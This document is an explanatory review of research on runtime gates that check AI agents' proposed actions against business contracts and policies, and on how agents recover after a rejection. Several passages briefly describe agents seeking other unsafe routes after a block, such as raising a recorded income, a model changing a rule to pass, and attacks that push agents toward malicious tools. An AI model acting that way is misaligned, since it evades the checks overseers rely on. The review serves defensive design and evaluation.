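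One method computes two sets of situations. To find the first, it starts with every situation that is safe at present. It removes any in which some proposal leaves the software with no intervention that is sure to lead to another situation in the set, and repeats this until there are none left to remove. In the situations that remain, the software can stay safe indefinitely.

The second set starts with the situations in which the software has verified that the task is complete. Each round adds any situation from which an intervention is sure to lead safely to one already in the set. The number of rounds gives the most steps that completion can take. The first set contains every situation in the second, along with some others.

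If the agent's goal is to issue a loan, the infeasible loan case belongs only to the first set, because the software can withhold an offer forever without breaking the contract. But exclusion from the second set is weaker than a proof of infeasibility. It means that no plan is guaranteed to finish, though one might still finish if the environment responds favourably.

Zhong and Zhu tested four versions of such software with a language model making the proposals. They ran each version 450 times and counted the 428 runs in which the model's proposals stayed within the range that their analysis assumed. None of the versions broke a safety condition in these runs, but they differed in how much they finished:

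| Version | Tasks completed | Completion verified |
|---|---|---|
| Full information, authority and checks on results | 428 | 428 |
| No live information about the backend systems | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted authority to choose a route | 410 | 410 |
| No check that an action took effect | 410 | Not possible |

All four versions would look equally good if judged on safety alone. The version without live information completed nothing because it could not tell which backend system was authoritative. Each possibility called for a different action, and only waiting was safe under both. So when a fact is missing, each possible value may allow a compliant action even though no single action complies under all of them. The system then needs to obtain the fact, because searching longer over the same information would not help. These controlled tests were built to reproduce the predicted failures, so the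 completion rates don't indicate how often such failures occur in practice.

### Terms that a program cannot check

Everything so far depends on software being able to test each term. "Logs are retained for 24 months" is easy to test, but "the disclosure is adequate" requires judgement. Someone has to decide which terms software can test, and it is tempting to leave that decision to a language model.

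Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) could sort 832 conditions into those that a fixed procedure can settle and those that need judgement. Rhodes measured agreement between pairs of models with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.92 and 0.99 on clear cases, but between 0.20 and 0.50 on 231 conditions taken from the EU AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which regulates American brokers.

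The models made different mistakes on these regulatory texts. Llama labelled 37% of the conditions that needed judgement as checkable, while GPT-4o sent 74% of the checkable conditions to a judge. GPT-4o was the most cautious model on regulation but the least cautious on the rules of a working credit agent, where it labelled 71% of the conditions that needed judgement as checkable. All four models leaned towards that mistake on the credit agent's rules.

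All four models called 41 of the credit agent's 73 conditions checkable, and they were right about 83% of those, compared with 97% on the regulatory texts. Agreement between models was therefore a poor safeguard for the credit agent's rules. Rhodes suggests that these rules mislead models by mentioning data fields. For example, a rule about recording a customer's consent seems checkable with a simple lookup, but if the agent itself fills in the consent field, the lookup only confirms what the agent wrote.

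Rhodes's alternative, COVER, writes the check and then tests how it behaves. The check must use fields that the agent cannot write, respond when someone changes a relevant value, and give the same result when the record is reworded. COVER accepted 20 of the 73 conditions, three of them wrongly. Its 85% precision is only slightly better than that of unanimous agreement, and it leaves many more conditions for a judge. The exact error rates are uncertain because all 73 conditions come from one agent and only 24 of them need judgement. A language model supplied the reference answers for the regulatory texts, although agreement was similarly low on 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted.

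A system can sometimes prove that no compliant action exists even when some terms need judgement. If the list of actions stays the same, adding a term can only remove actions from the compliant set. Once the lender's arithmetic has excluded every loan, a further rule that the loan must suit the applicant's needs cannot make one compliant. Proving that a compliant action exists is harder, because the action must also satisfy the terms that need judgement. The $24,000 loan in the first variant passes the arithmetic, but under such a rule someone would still have to judge whether it is suitable.

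### Gates that reject everything

A gate that wrongly rejects compliant actions can make feasible cases look infeasible, and checks that language models write often have this fault. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects an agent's solution, for each of 222 tasks. Hidden tests then ran the verifiers on valid and invalid solutions. Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid ones.

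Most of the wrong rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution they were given. In detailed records for nine of the models, these verifiers accounted for 87.9% to 96.0% of the valid solutions rejected. The problem persists with stronger models. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, the top scorer under the study's common set-up, 68 to 75 of the 222 verifiers rejected everything.

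In one banking task, the agent had to submit a credit card application and record why the customer wanted to close an account. The verifier rejected all nine valid solutions because each included a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes, which was missing from the verifier's list of permitted tools. The model had tested its verifier on its own sample solution, but that sample also left out the lookup, and even then it never passed.

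Yin and colleagues closely examined 16 faulty verifiers. For eight of them, the model had tried only solutions that the mistaken check happened to allow, and for the other eight, it had never seen a valid solution pass. They chose these examples to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each mistake is. The verifiers also judged complete solutions instead of single proposals, so the acceptance rates for business gates could be quite different.

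Even so, an organisation should not treat a gate's rejections as evidence that no compliant action exists until it has seen the gate accept something. The lender could submit a $30,000 loan for an applicant with the same income and no debts, which plainly complies. It should then vary whatever the contract leaves open, such as the amount, the term or the order of permitted lookups, because a gate may accept the one example its author had in mind and reject other compliant ones. A solver can supply more compliant examples, but they are a useful test only if the solver's rules and the gate's code were written independently, since a mistake in a shared translation of the contract would appear in both.

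## How does a system search for a compliant alternative?

After a gate rejects a proposal, a compliant action may still exist. The simplest systems drop the rejected action and let the agent continue. Others explain the rejection and ask for a new proposal, and the most formal ones compute a replacement with a solver. In the first variant of the loan example, the choice of method affects whether the applicant hears about the $24,000 loan.

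### Blocking and explaining

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) compares four responses to a violation. In this system, a language model writes each policy as a short program, and a verifier proves that the program meets conditions derived from the policy. At run time, the program checks each action before it takes effect. The proof does not cover the program's inputs, which a language model extracts from the agent's text and could get wrong.

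The last column of the table applies the four responses to the loan.

| Response | What it stops | What follows | Effect on the $30,000 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task termination | The whole task | A notice explains the violation | The applicant gets no offer, although $24,000 would comply |
| Action blocking | The offending action | The agent continues with later actions | The agent may go on to summarise a loan that does not exist |
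| Tool execution halt | Only the offending tool call, even if the same action includes other calls | The agent gets no result from that call | The agent has to guess why the offer failed |
| Collaborative re-planning | Nothing | The agent learns which policy it violated and makes a new plan | The agent can lower the amount, but can also go ahead with $30,000 |

Re-planning gives the agent the most useful information, but in the tests some attacks succeeded because nothing stopped the agent from acting anyway. Miculicich and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with the tool halt, so that the agent gets an explanation and the offending call never runs.

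The comparison of these responses used attacks, in which someone tries to make the agent use a malicious tool. If the malicious call is dropped, the agent can still do its original job. In the loan example, the rejected offer is the job, so the agent has nothing useful left to do if the system only blocks it. An explanation therefore matters more in business cases.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a gate that blocks forbidden actions and returns feedback. Its policies are written in Datalog, a language of if-then rules about recorded facts. Before an action runs, FORGE collects facts about the action, the user's identity and earlier events that may have influenced the action. If any rule leads to a denial, FORGE blocks the action, even if another rule allows it. The agent then receives a message or a trace of how the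 denial followed from the facts.

If no rule allows or denies the action, FORGE applies a default that the organisation has chosen. This default must be denial if the system is to fail closed. Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false, so a prohibition that depends on a debt record has no effect when the record is missing. Writing the term as a permission that requires the record is safer, because an offer without the record then has no permission and the default denial blocks it.

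A system that explains why it rejected an action also needs to limit retries, or the agent could keep proposing actions forever. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that can pass a tool call, block it or return corrective feedback, such as the name of a missing parameter. After feedback, the agent revises its plan and tries again, up to a limit that the organisation sets. If the agent reaches the limit, the gate blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the whole interaction and all the feedback.

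The three checks look for invalid arguments, skipped tools and redundant calls. When an action exceeds a business cap, the feedback needs to be more specific and include the term, its limit and the figures that exceeded it. If the lender's agent receives "the new payment would be $623 and the limit is $500", it can calculate a smaller loan. If it receives only "policy violation", it doesn't know what to change.

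Blocking an action can also lead an agent to commit a different violation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports an experiment in which agents found other unsafe routes after a gate blocked their actions. For example, an agent that learns about the debt cap might try to raise the applicant's recorded income. The gate must therefore check each new proposal in full and take its figures from records that the agent cannot change.

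### Replacing a single call

Dantas and colleagues classify Agent-C as a system that monitors and blocks actions, but it also helps the model produce a replacement. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C's design for rules about the sequence of tool calls and the records those calls affect. In one test case, a customer named Sofia Li asks to return a camera, and the agent tries to look up her order without confirming her identity. The rule allows the lookup only if the agent has already found the user by email, the order exists, and the order belongs to that user.

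Agent-C handles a proposed call in these steps:

1. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments.
2. Agent-C adds the call to the record of earlier calls and asks a solver whether the extended record satisfies the rules.
3. If it does, the call runs.
4. If it does not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another, with a penalty that makes the same violation less likely.
5. If the retry budget runs out, Agent-C records an error that lists possible reasons. The model sees this error the next time it generates a call.

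With models whose weights are public, Agent-C can erase only the faulty part of the call and continue from there. Commercial providers do not expose all the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt their models to write the whole call again.

In the camera case, the compliant alternative is to run the missing identity check. Once that check succeeds, the original order lookup complies with the contract. So if a system bans repeating rejected proposals, it must lift the ban when the relevant facts change.

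The solver in Agent-C tests only the calls that the model suggests, so running out of budget does not prove that the case is infeasible. The resulting error also does not end the task, because the agent can start another round of attempts at its next step. An organisation that uses this method therefore needs a separate limit on the whole task.

Another test case shows that a compliant alternative may not resolve the customer's request. A customer who paid by credit card demands a refund to a PayPal account. The policy allows a refund to the original card or to an existing gift card, so compliant refunds may exist, but the customer is instructed to reject the policy and refuse a transfer to a person. With Agent-C, the agent refused the PayPal refund and escalated the case anyway. It could not choose the credit card for him because he had asked for something else.

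### Repairing the plan

Checking tool calls one at a time can leave an agent partway through a task it can no longer finish. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by checking a whole plan before the agent uses any tools. Each plan is a flowchart with conditions on its branches and two kinds of ending: one for a completed task and one for a task that cannot safely proceed.

In one example, a customer wants to cancel a reservation. The policy requires the agent to check that no flight has been flown, and it allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking. The model's first plan looks up the reservation and checks when it was booked but skips the flown-flight check. A verifier finds the omission, and the model repairs the plan before changing the reservation.

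The verifier checks three properties:

- Every tool call meets that tool's own requirements.
- The plan cannot get stuck between steps.
- Every possible route through the plan follows the policy.

The policy check also covers steps that a rule requires after an action, such as reading a file back after writing to it. A gate that checks only the proposed write cannot establish that the agent will read the file back, but the verifier can reject a plan that omits that step.

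The model has a fixed number of attempts to repair its plan. If none passes every check, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan and warns the agent about the rules that remain unproved. A separate gate still checks each tool call during the task, because the plan may be incomplete and the agent may depart from it.

During the task, the agent sees a worklist of only the steps and conditions that remain, so it doesn't have to work out where it is in the task from a long conversation. For example, if the reservation turns out to be 26 hours old, the condition for cancelling fails. That branch is removed from the worklist, leaving only the route to a refusal.

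In Soteria, if the gate blocks a call, the agent looks for another branch on the worklist. If there is none, it falls back on its own reasoning, guided by the plan and the reason for the block. By default the agent may choose steps outside the worklist, but a strict mode permits only the steps in the plan.

Plan repair is most useful when a step is missing or the steps are in the wrong order. It helps less with the loan, where the steps are correct and only the amount is wrong. The guarantees also depend on accurate tool descriptions. If a tool's result contradicts its description, Soteria aborts the task because the proof relied on that description.

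### Choosing the closest compliant action

A solver can also choose the replacement itself. Instead of asking whether one proposal complies, the system asks for the compliant action that differs least from the original proposal. If a₀ is the rejected proposal, F(s) is the compliant set and d measures the difference between two actions, the solver looks for

the a in F(s) that minimises d(a, a₀).

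For the loan, only the amount can change, so d is the difference in dollars. The largest whole-dollar amount with a payment of $500 or less is $24,086. If the lender makes loans only in multiples of $1,000, the largest compliant amount is $24,000.

Unlike retrying with a language model, using a solver can also end the search early, because the solver can prove that no compliant action exists.

Choosing how to measure the difference is harder when several things can change. Suppose the lender also allows shorter terms. A $24,000 loan over 60 months and a $20,000 loan over 48 months both cost about $498 a month. Neither is closer to her request in every respect. The larger loan is closer to the amount she requested, but its total interest is about $5,890, compared with $3,890 for the smaller one.

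A lender that earns interest has a reason to prefer the larger loan. The contract should therefore specify the measure for comparing alternatives, so that someone has to approve it and the agent doesn't choose it case by case. When customers are likely to disagree about the trade-off, the system can present both options.

The solver's answer is best treated as another proposal, which still has to pass the gate and any human review that the contract requires.

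### A recovery procedure

These methods can be combined in one procedure. The organisation first limits the number of proposals, and software outside the model counts them.

1. Save the request, the current facts and the version of the contract. Start an empty list of rejected proposals.
2. Get a proposal from the agent, a verified plan or a solver, and count it against the budget.
3. Convert the proposal to a standard form. If it is already on the rejected list, discard it and go to step 7.
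4. Check the proposal against every applicable term, using current facts. Do not reuse a pass from an earlier proposal.
5. If every term passes, carry out the action and end the search. If the action changes what the customer asked for, present it as an offer and wait for consent.
6. If a term fails, add the proposal to the rejected list and return the term and the relevant figures to the agent. If no term fails but a required fact is missing, leave the procedure and hold or escalate the case as the contract requires.
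7. If the budget allows another proposal, return to step 2. If it does not, or if a solver has proved that the compliant set is empty, go to step 8.
8. Withhold the action, tell the customer, and send the case to a person with the rejected proposals and the reasons. Record it as infeasible only if there is a proof. Otherwise, record an incomplete search.

Under a contract like Song's, the exit in step 8 is an acceptable outcome, so an agent has one less reason to keep trying actions until one passes.

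With a budget of five, a run on the first loan variant might look like this:

| Attempt | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30,000 | Rejected, because the payment is about $623 and only $500 is available |
| 2 | $30,000, with a note that the applicant expects a pay rise | Discarded as a repeat |
| 3 | $24,500 | Rejected, because the payment is about $509 |
| 4 | $24,000 | Passes, with a payment of about $498 and total debt payments just under 40% of income |

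A second attempt that only rewords the proposal or adds an argument counts as a repeat, because the standard form contains only the fields that the contract tests.

The $24,000 loan is a counteroffer, because the applicant asked for $30,000. The gate has established only that the lender may offer her less. She may need the full amount, or prefer to borrow elsewhere. Until she accepts, the agent should not create the loan or record the request as fulfilled. If she accepts a week later, the gate must check the loan again before any money moves, because her debts may have changed. If she declines, the case ends without a loan even though a compliant one existed.

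A ban on exact repeats does not make the search efficient, because an agent that lowers its offer by $1,000 each time would still use up this budget. The payment rises with the loan amount, so the rejection at $30,000 also rules out every larger loan at the same rate and term. The system can add this range to the rejected list and use the $500 limit to calculate where the compliant range begins.

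The list applies only to the facts and contract version under which the gate made its decisions. If the applicant pays off a debt that costs her $130 a month, the $30,000 loan complies and the system should consider it again. The budget should not reset at the same time, or an agent could gain unlimited attempts by making small changes to the record.

### When the state already breaks the contract

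In the cases so far, the system complies with the contract before the agent acts. Sometimes, though, a limit has already been exceeded when the agent starts, and no single action can restore full compliance. A gate that accepts only full compliance then blocks every partial repair, so the system stays in breach.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *SiLR* using simulated power grids with overloaded lines that took the agent several actions to relieve. The grids never recovered in tests where a gate accepted only an action that made the whole repair by itself. The researchers needed a rule that allowed partial repairs but blocked any action that made another problem worse.

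Zhou and colleagues show why it is unsafe to accept every action that lowers the sum of all the excesses. Two lines may each have an overload of 10, for a total of 20. An action that changes the overloads to 19 and 0.1 lowers the total to 19.1 but nearly doubles the overload on one line.

The same arithmetic applies to business limits. Suppose two departments are each $10,000 over budget. An agent moves $9,000 of costs from the first to the second and cuts another $900 from the first. The first department is now $100 over and the second is $19,000 over. A gate that checks only the total overage would count this as an improvement, because the total fell from $20,000 to $19,100.

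A different single score does not solve the problem. Suppose one limit is exceeded by 2 in situation X, while that limit and a second one are each exceeded by 0.9 in situation Y. Moving from X to Y creates a new breach, and moving from Y to X more than doubles the excess on the first limit. A careful gate should refuse both moves. But any single score ranks X no worse than Y, or Y no worse than X, so a gate that relies on it accepts at least one of them.

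Zhou and colleagues' system, SiLR, compares each limit separately. Let S be the set of limits that are exceeded, and σᵢ the amount by which limit i is exceeded. In its strict form, the rule admits an action only if

S(after) ⊆ S(before), and σᵢ(after) ≤ σᵢ(before) for every limit i.

SiLR tests each proposed action on a copy of the simulator and requires that it neither create a new breach nor worsen an existing one. It returns PASS if no limit is exceeded any longer, SAFE_PROGRESS if some breaches remain but the action meets this requirement, and FAIL otherwise, in which case the agent must propose another action from the same state. Accepting a failed action because it reduces the total breach can leave the agent in a state from which it finds no further improvement.

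The working version lets each existing excess grow by up to 5% per step. This growth can compound, so an excess could grow by about 48% over the eight steps of a test run without violating the guarantee. Comparing each step with the starting state as well would keep the total growth within 5%.

This method has two limits in business. The system must predict the result of an action, which is realistic for a grid simulator or a budget calculation but much less so for a customer's reply. The rule also blocks repairs that must first make something worse. For example, a department may need to pay an overdue bill before it can claim a rebate, and the payment takes it further over budget. A person would have to authorise such a step.

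The contract also needs a separate rule for these situations, because an action that reduces an excess but leaves the limit exceeded is not compliant in the ordinary sense. The organisation must state which limits allow partial repairs and what counts as progress. Otherwise, a gate that fails closed will correctly block those repairs.

### Prepared repairs for soft limits

SiLR decides whether to accept a repair, but the agent still has to think of one. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead let the authors of a contract prepare repairs in advance. Their contracts contain a recovery map,

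R : (I_soft ∪ G_soft) × S → A*.

I_soft is the set of soft invariants, G_soft is the set of soft rules on authority, S is the set of states, and A* is the set of possible action sequences. The map takes a violated soft term and the current state and returns a sequence of corrective actions. Suppose a soft term requires every message about a loan offer to state the interest rate. If the agent omits the rate, the map could return two actions, sending a corrected message and then recording the correction in the file.

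The map is partial, so some combinations of term and state may have no prepared repair. In those cases, the agent has to use a more general search or escalate. The definition does not require corrective actions to satisfy the hard limits, so the system should check each corrective action at the gate like any other proposal.

The map does not cover hard limits. If one is breached, the organisation will often still want to limit the damage by offsetting the effects or using a rule like SiLR's, but it should record the breach even if the repair succeeds.

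Soft compliance is defined as the share of soft terms that hold, which can hide a failing term much as a summed score can. With ten soft terms and a tolerated shortfall of 0.1, one term can fail for the whole session without triggering the time limit for recovery, because the score stays at 0.9, which is within the tolerance.

An agent can also recover and then break the same terms again. With a recovery window of three turns, it could alternate indefinitely between three turns below the required score and one turn in compliance. It would meet the definition while violating the terms three-quarters of the time. An organisation can close both gaps by setting a time limit for each soft term and capping the total number of turns in violation.

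### Can recovery loosen a limit?

Any system that searches for a way past a rejection can find that the easiest way is to change the rule. A language model did this with the colouring problem in Sarkar's experiments.

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, object to automatic loosening in general. They argue that if a system can relax its own thresholds, an attacker can manipulate it into doing so, and it will then treat unsafe actions as acceptable. In their framework, RiskGate, each stage of checking can restrict an earlier decision but never relax it. An automatic controller can adjust the settings only within

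{u′ ≤ u_current} ∪ {STOP},

where a lower u means a tighter setting. The controller can keep the present setting, tighten it or stop the agent.

This objection does not apply to the recovery map as Bhardwaj and colleagues define it, because their map returns actions for the agent to take, while RiskGate's controller chooses new settings. When an agent sends a corrected message, the rule about interest rates, the hard limits, the tolerated shortfall and the recovery window all stay the same. The loan procedure is safe for the same reason, because it changes the loan amount but not the 40% cap.

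A careless implementation could still let the system loosen its contract instead of complying with it. The definition allows any sequence of actions, so a repair might include calling a tool that edits the policy or raises a spending limit. Palumbo and colleagues exclude this possibility from FORGE's guarantees by assuming that no policy authorises an agent to modify the policy itself. Developers could also loosen the contract by letting the system lengthen the recovery window whenever repairs take too long, or reclassify a hard limit as soft after repeated failures.

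SiLR applies a fixed 5% tolerance to each step relative to the one before, so the total excess it permits can grow with every step. An attacker who controls the agent's proposals could try to exploit this. Comparing each step with the starting state instead would protect better against such an attack.

Tightening can also go wrong. Marín and Chaudhary themselves describe a cycle in which sparse data about a group of customers lead to strict thresholds, which cause more blocks, which then seem to justify the thresholds. A controller that can only tighten cannot undo such a mistake. It always has a permitted move only because stopping the agent counts as one. They assume it can usually avoid stopping, but they have not yet tested this. They support one-way control with theory and worked examples but no quantitative experiments.

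Organisations therefore need a way to relax limits that prove too strict, but it should be separate from recovery. A person with authority over the limit can review the rejected cases and approve a new version. Song's method makes this easier to trace by letting organisations store fast-changing limits in a file with its own version number. For example, the lender might raise its cap to 40.5%, and the agent could then start a new search under the new contract. The agent should not be able to raise the cap itself to finish the old search.

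## How often does recovery succeed, and what does enforcement cost?

A recovery procedure is worth having only if agents often find a compliant action after a rejection, and if the checks aren't too expensive or slow and don't block too much legitimate work. Several experiments published in 2026 measured this, three of them using τ²-bench, the simulated customer-service tasks mentioned earlier. In each task, an agent works for an airline, a shop or a telecoms company under a written policy, and a language model plays the customer. The score depends mainly on the final state of the company's records.

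### What agents do after a denial

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements on 278 of these tasks. In the first, the agent used its tools with no gate. In the second, a gate blocked any call that broke the policy and reported only that the call had not run. In the third, the gate also reported which rule the call had broken and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. Each of five Qwen models, ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted every task once per arrangement.

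| | No gate | Gate without explanation | Gate with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that ran | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked calls | None | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions denied | None | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions later recovered | None | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Explanations raised the recovery rate from 5.5% to 9.1% (p = 0.02, so a gap this large would appear about one time in 50 if explanations made no difference). They also reduced the number of times the 2-billion-parameter model tried each denied action, from about 1.9 to 1.4.

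The effect of explanations on whole tasks is less certain. Task success was 68.9% without them and 70.9% with them, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Compared with having no gate, unexplained denials significantly lowered success (p = 0.007), while the smaller drop with explanations could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

Even with explanations, more than 90% of denied actions never went through. Some of them never should have. Sankar and colleagues sorted the 1,613 policy denials from both gated arrangements by what would have fixed them:

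| Fix required | Denials |
|---|---|
| A tool from the agent's own set | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as confirming the customer's identity | 298 |
| Different values in the call | 252 |
| None, because the action was already done | 191 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| None, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

In 344 cases (21%), the agent had no reason to try again. Recovery is also defined narrowly, counting only denied actions that the agent carried out after meeting the missing requirement. Lowering a loan from $30,000 to $24,000 would be a different action, so it might not count. The 9.1% recovery rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often customers end up with something useful.

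Agents that recovered after a denial tended to complete the task more often. When denials came with explanations, 35 of the 48 recovered actions were in completed tasks. Agents that received a denial and recovered nothing completed only about 35% of their tasks, with or without explanations. Part of this gap may exist because recovery is easier in easier tasks.

Sankar and colleagues also tested an automatic repair search on the recorded denials. For 88 of the 252 denials that needed different values, it found a change and proved that the policy allowed it, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. Most of these repairs sent a refund to the original payment method. The search ran only after the tasks had ended, so its effect on task success is unknown. The agents had made the same change in 22 of the 88 cases and completed the task in 16 of those 22, compared with 7 of the other 66.

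### When blocking an action raises task success

The gate in *LEANGUARD* slightly lowered overall success, but Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that blocking can raise it. They tested GPT-4o mini on the 50 airline tasks, where the tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. In 78% of the failures, the final records were wrong although no tool had reported an error.

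Four hand-written gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, with 250 runs in each condition. A second experiment with 750 runs in each condition gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding in all five attempts on 26% of tasks with the gates, compared with 8% without them.

Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something. Success on these rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose by 5 points, which could be chance.

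Two tasks show why blocking helps only sometimes. In one, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The correct result is to leave the booking alone, so blocking the cancellation is enough. Agents with the gate succeeded in all 16 runs, while agents without it succeeded at most once in 16. In the other task, the gate kept blocking the agent, which never found a compliant plan and failed all five runs.

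The gates added nothing where the tools already enforced the policy. On eight shop tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with the gates, a difference that could be chance. Most of the drop came from a mistake in one gate, which rejected corrected requests that the shop's own tool would have accepted. On BFCL, a general test of tool use, the gate never blocked anything.

Individual gates varied in quality. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly, and accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, 40 of them wrongly. To avoid further false rejections, Reddy and colleagues let a call run if a gate crashed (failing open), so their success rates don't measure how failing closed would affect success.

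FORGE, the gate with if-then policy rules, produced a similar pattern with stronger models. Palumbo and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on each airline and shop task four times with FORGE and four times without it, for 1,968 runs in each condition. With FORGE, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop tasks.

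FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 airline and 72 shop combinations of a task and a model. In these combinations, average success was 31.1 points higher with FORGE for the airline and 8.3 points higher for the shop. The chance of succeeding in all four runs rose by 45.5 points for the airline and 18.1 for the shop. Combinations without a blocked action changed little, as one would expect if the blocking caused the gains.

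Not every model benefited. Gemini's success rate on the airline tasks fell from 82.5% to 81.0%, and the share of tasks it completed in all four runs fell from 76% to 68%.

The airline results were better than the shop results in all three studies. In *LEANGUARD*, the gate with explanations raised airline success by 2.4 points and lowered shop success by 7.9. This fits Reddy and colleagues' explanation that a gate helps most when the tools accept forbidden requests. Overly strict rules may also have contributed to the drop in shop success. Two of them went beyond the benchmark's policy and blocked 164 calls that no other rule would have stopped.

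### Faults of form, and missing authority or evidence

Whether a second attempt can succeed depends on what was wrong with the first. *LayerRAG-Bench* (Shams, 2026) tested this with agents that answer questions from company documents. Shams introduced one fault at a time into 240 questions about invented company policies and ran nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Half the runs included a repair step that converted tool results in an unexpected format to the expected one. Each percentage below covers 2,160 runs.

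| Fault | Success without repair | Success with repair | What the agent lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed data format (schema drift) | 0% | 91.3% | The expected format |
| Denied permission | 0% | 0% | Authority to read the document |
| Missing tool output | 0% | 0% | The evidence itself |
| Out-of-date index | 0% | 0% | The current document |
| Wrong session | 0% | 0% | The right customer's context |
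| Partial timeout | 31.4% | 30.8% | The rest of the output |

With schema drift, all the information was there but in the wrong form, so the system could fix the fault without asking anyone. In the other cases, something was missing that reformatting couldn't supply. For example, if a lender's agent writes "30k" in a field for whole numbers, its software can correct the entry and resubmit it. But if the credit file is missing, the agent needs the file, and if the loan is above its authority, it needs a person who has that authority.

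The zeros are partly a result of the scoring. Shams's main score counts every abstention as a failure, even when withholding an answer was correct. A smaller test with one model and eight questions gave credit for both correct answers and safe abstentions. Adding controls raised the share of safe results from 50% to 100% of 72 cases, but the strict success rate barely changed, going from 34.7% to 33.3%.

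An answer in the right form can also be wrong. In about 78% of the wrong-session runs, the answer matched the retrieved document but the document belonged to another session, so checking the answer against its source would not catch the error. In one example, the agent answered "30 days" when the correct answer was 45.

Missing authority can be easy to fix if there is an approved way to obtain it. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a group of GPT-4.1 agents that researched drug side effects and needed a supervisor's approval before querying an American database of drug labels. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs. When FORGE was in use, it blocked 40 attempts, and the agents then obtained approval and tried again. The agents reached the correct answer in all 15 runs both with and without FORGE.

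In Sankar and colleagues' second experiment, no such route existed. It used DTap, a benchmark that mixes ordinary business tasks with attacks, and allowed agents to read records but not change them. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecoms, where these tasks rarely required a change, success stayed at about 75%.

In 1,918 cases, an agent completed an ordinary task without the gate but failed with it. The gate's first intervention was refusing a patient's registration in 992 of these cases and refusing an unauthorised change in another 810. Clearer explanations could not have helped much, because the agents had no way to obtain the missing authority. The fall in success therefore mainly reflects the agents' limited permissions rather than their ability to recover.

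### Why solvable and infeasible cases need separate scores

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) studied recovery in a simulation of military medical evacuation. A scripted planner, with no language model, had to choose a facility for a casualty and send it the patient's record. The planner tried the fastest facility first, without applying the rules on who could receive the record. If the gate refused a facility, the planner tried the next one. If an authorisation was missing, the planner requested it and tried again.

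The experiment compared 400 episodes with the gate to 400 without it, with nothing else changed. Without the gate, the planner delivered every record but broke a rule in 77.0% of episodes. With the gate, it broke no rules and delivered 85.0% of the records. The gate refused at least one action in 308 episodes. The planner recovered and made a compliant delivery in 248 of these (80.5%) and abandoned the other 60.

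The planner abandoned about one in five recovery attempts. In all 60 of these episodes, it could not reach any compliant facility. It recovered whenever it could reach one, so a higher delivery rate would have required a violation.

Kekatos and colleagues also count 79 episodes with no compliant route but don't explain why the planner abandoned only 60. Some of the 79 may have involved records with no protected information, so the restrictions on sharing did not apply.

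The overall recovery rate also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose an agent finds a smaller, compliant loan for 90% of the rejected applicants who could have one. If no compliant loan exists for 20% of rejected applicants, the overall recovery rate is 72%. If the lender raises its minimum loan and that share grows to 50%, the rate falls to 45%, even though the agent is as good as before.

An organisation therefore needs at least two rates:

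- Recovery rate = compliant completions ÷ solvable cases
- Correct stopping rate = safe stops ÷ infeasible cases

It should count violations in both groups.

Calculating these rates requires knowing which cases are solvable. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) established this for 89 programming tasks before judging how 12 coding agents performed under security restrictions. The strictest policy limited network access, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights.

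They first ran each task's reference solution under this policy, and 50 still worked. For another 32 tasks, they wrote new solutions that complied. The remaining seven tasks required something the policy forbids, so no agent could complete them without violating it.

Across all 89 tasks, the agents' success rates fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points. Seven of the tasks are impossible under the policy, so an agent that had solved every task before would lose 7.9 points even if it did no worse on the rest. The smallest loss was Grok 4.5's 7.1 points, which is below 7.9. Davidovich and colleagues keep all 89 tasks in their main results because the seven show that some work is incompatible with the policy, but they also analyse the solvable tasks separately.

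Some failures also came from the tests, which in five tasks checked for details that the task had never required. After the test for one of these tasks was corrected, its success rate under the strictest policy rose from 0% to 80.6%.

When the restrictions caused an agent to fail, it usually ran out of time or submitted a wrong solution, and seldom stopped early. The agents received no explanation of the policy and saw only ordinary system errors, so they may have struggled to tell a forbidden action from a technical fault.

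### What the checks cost

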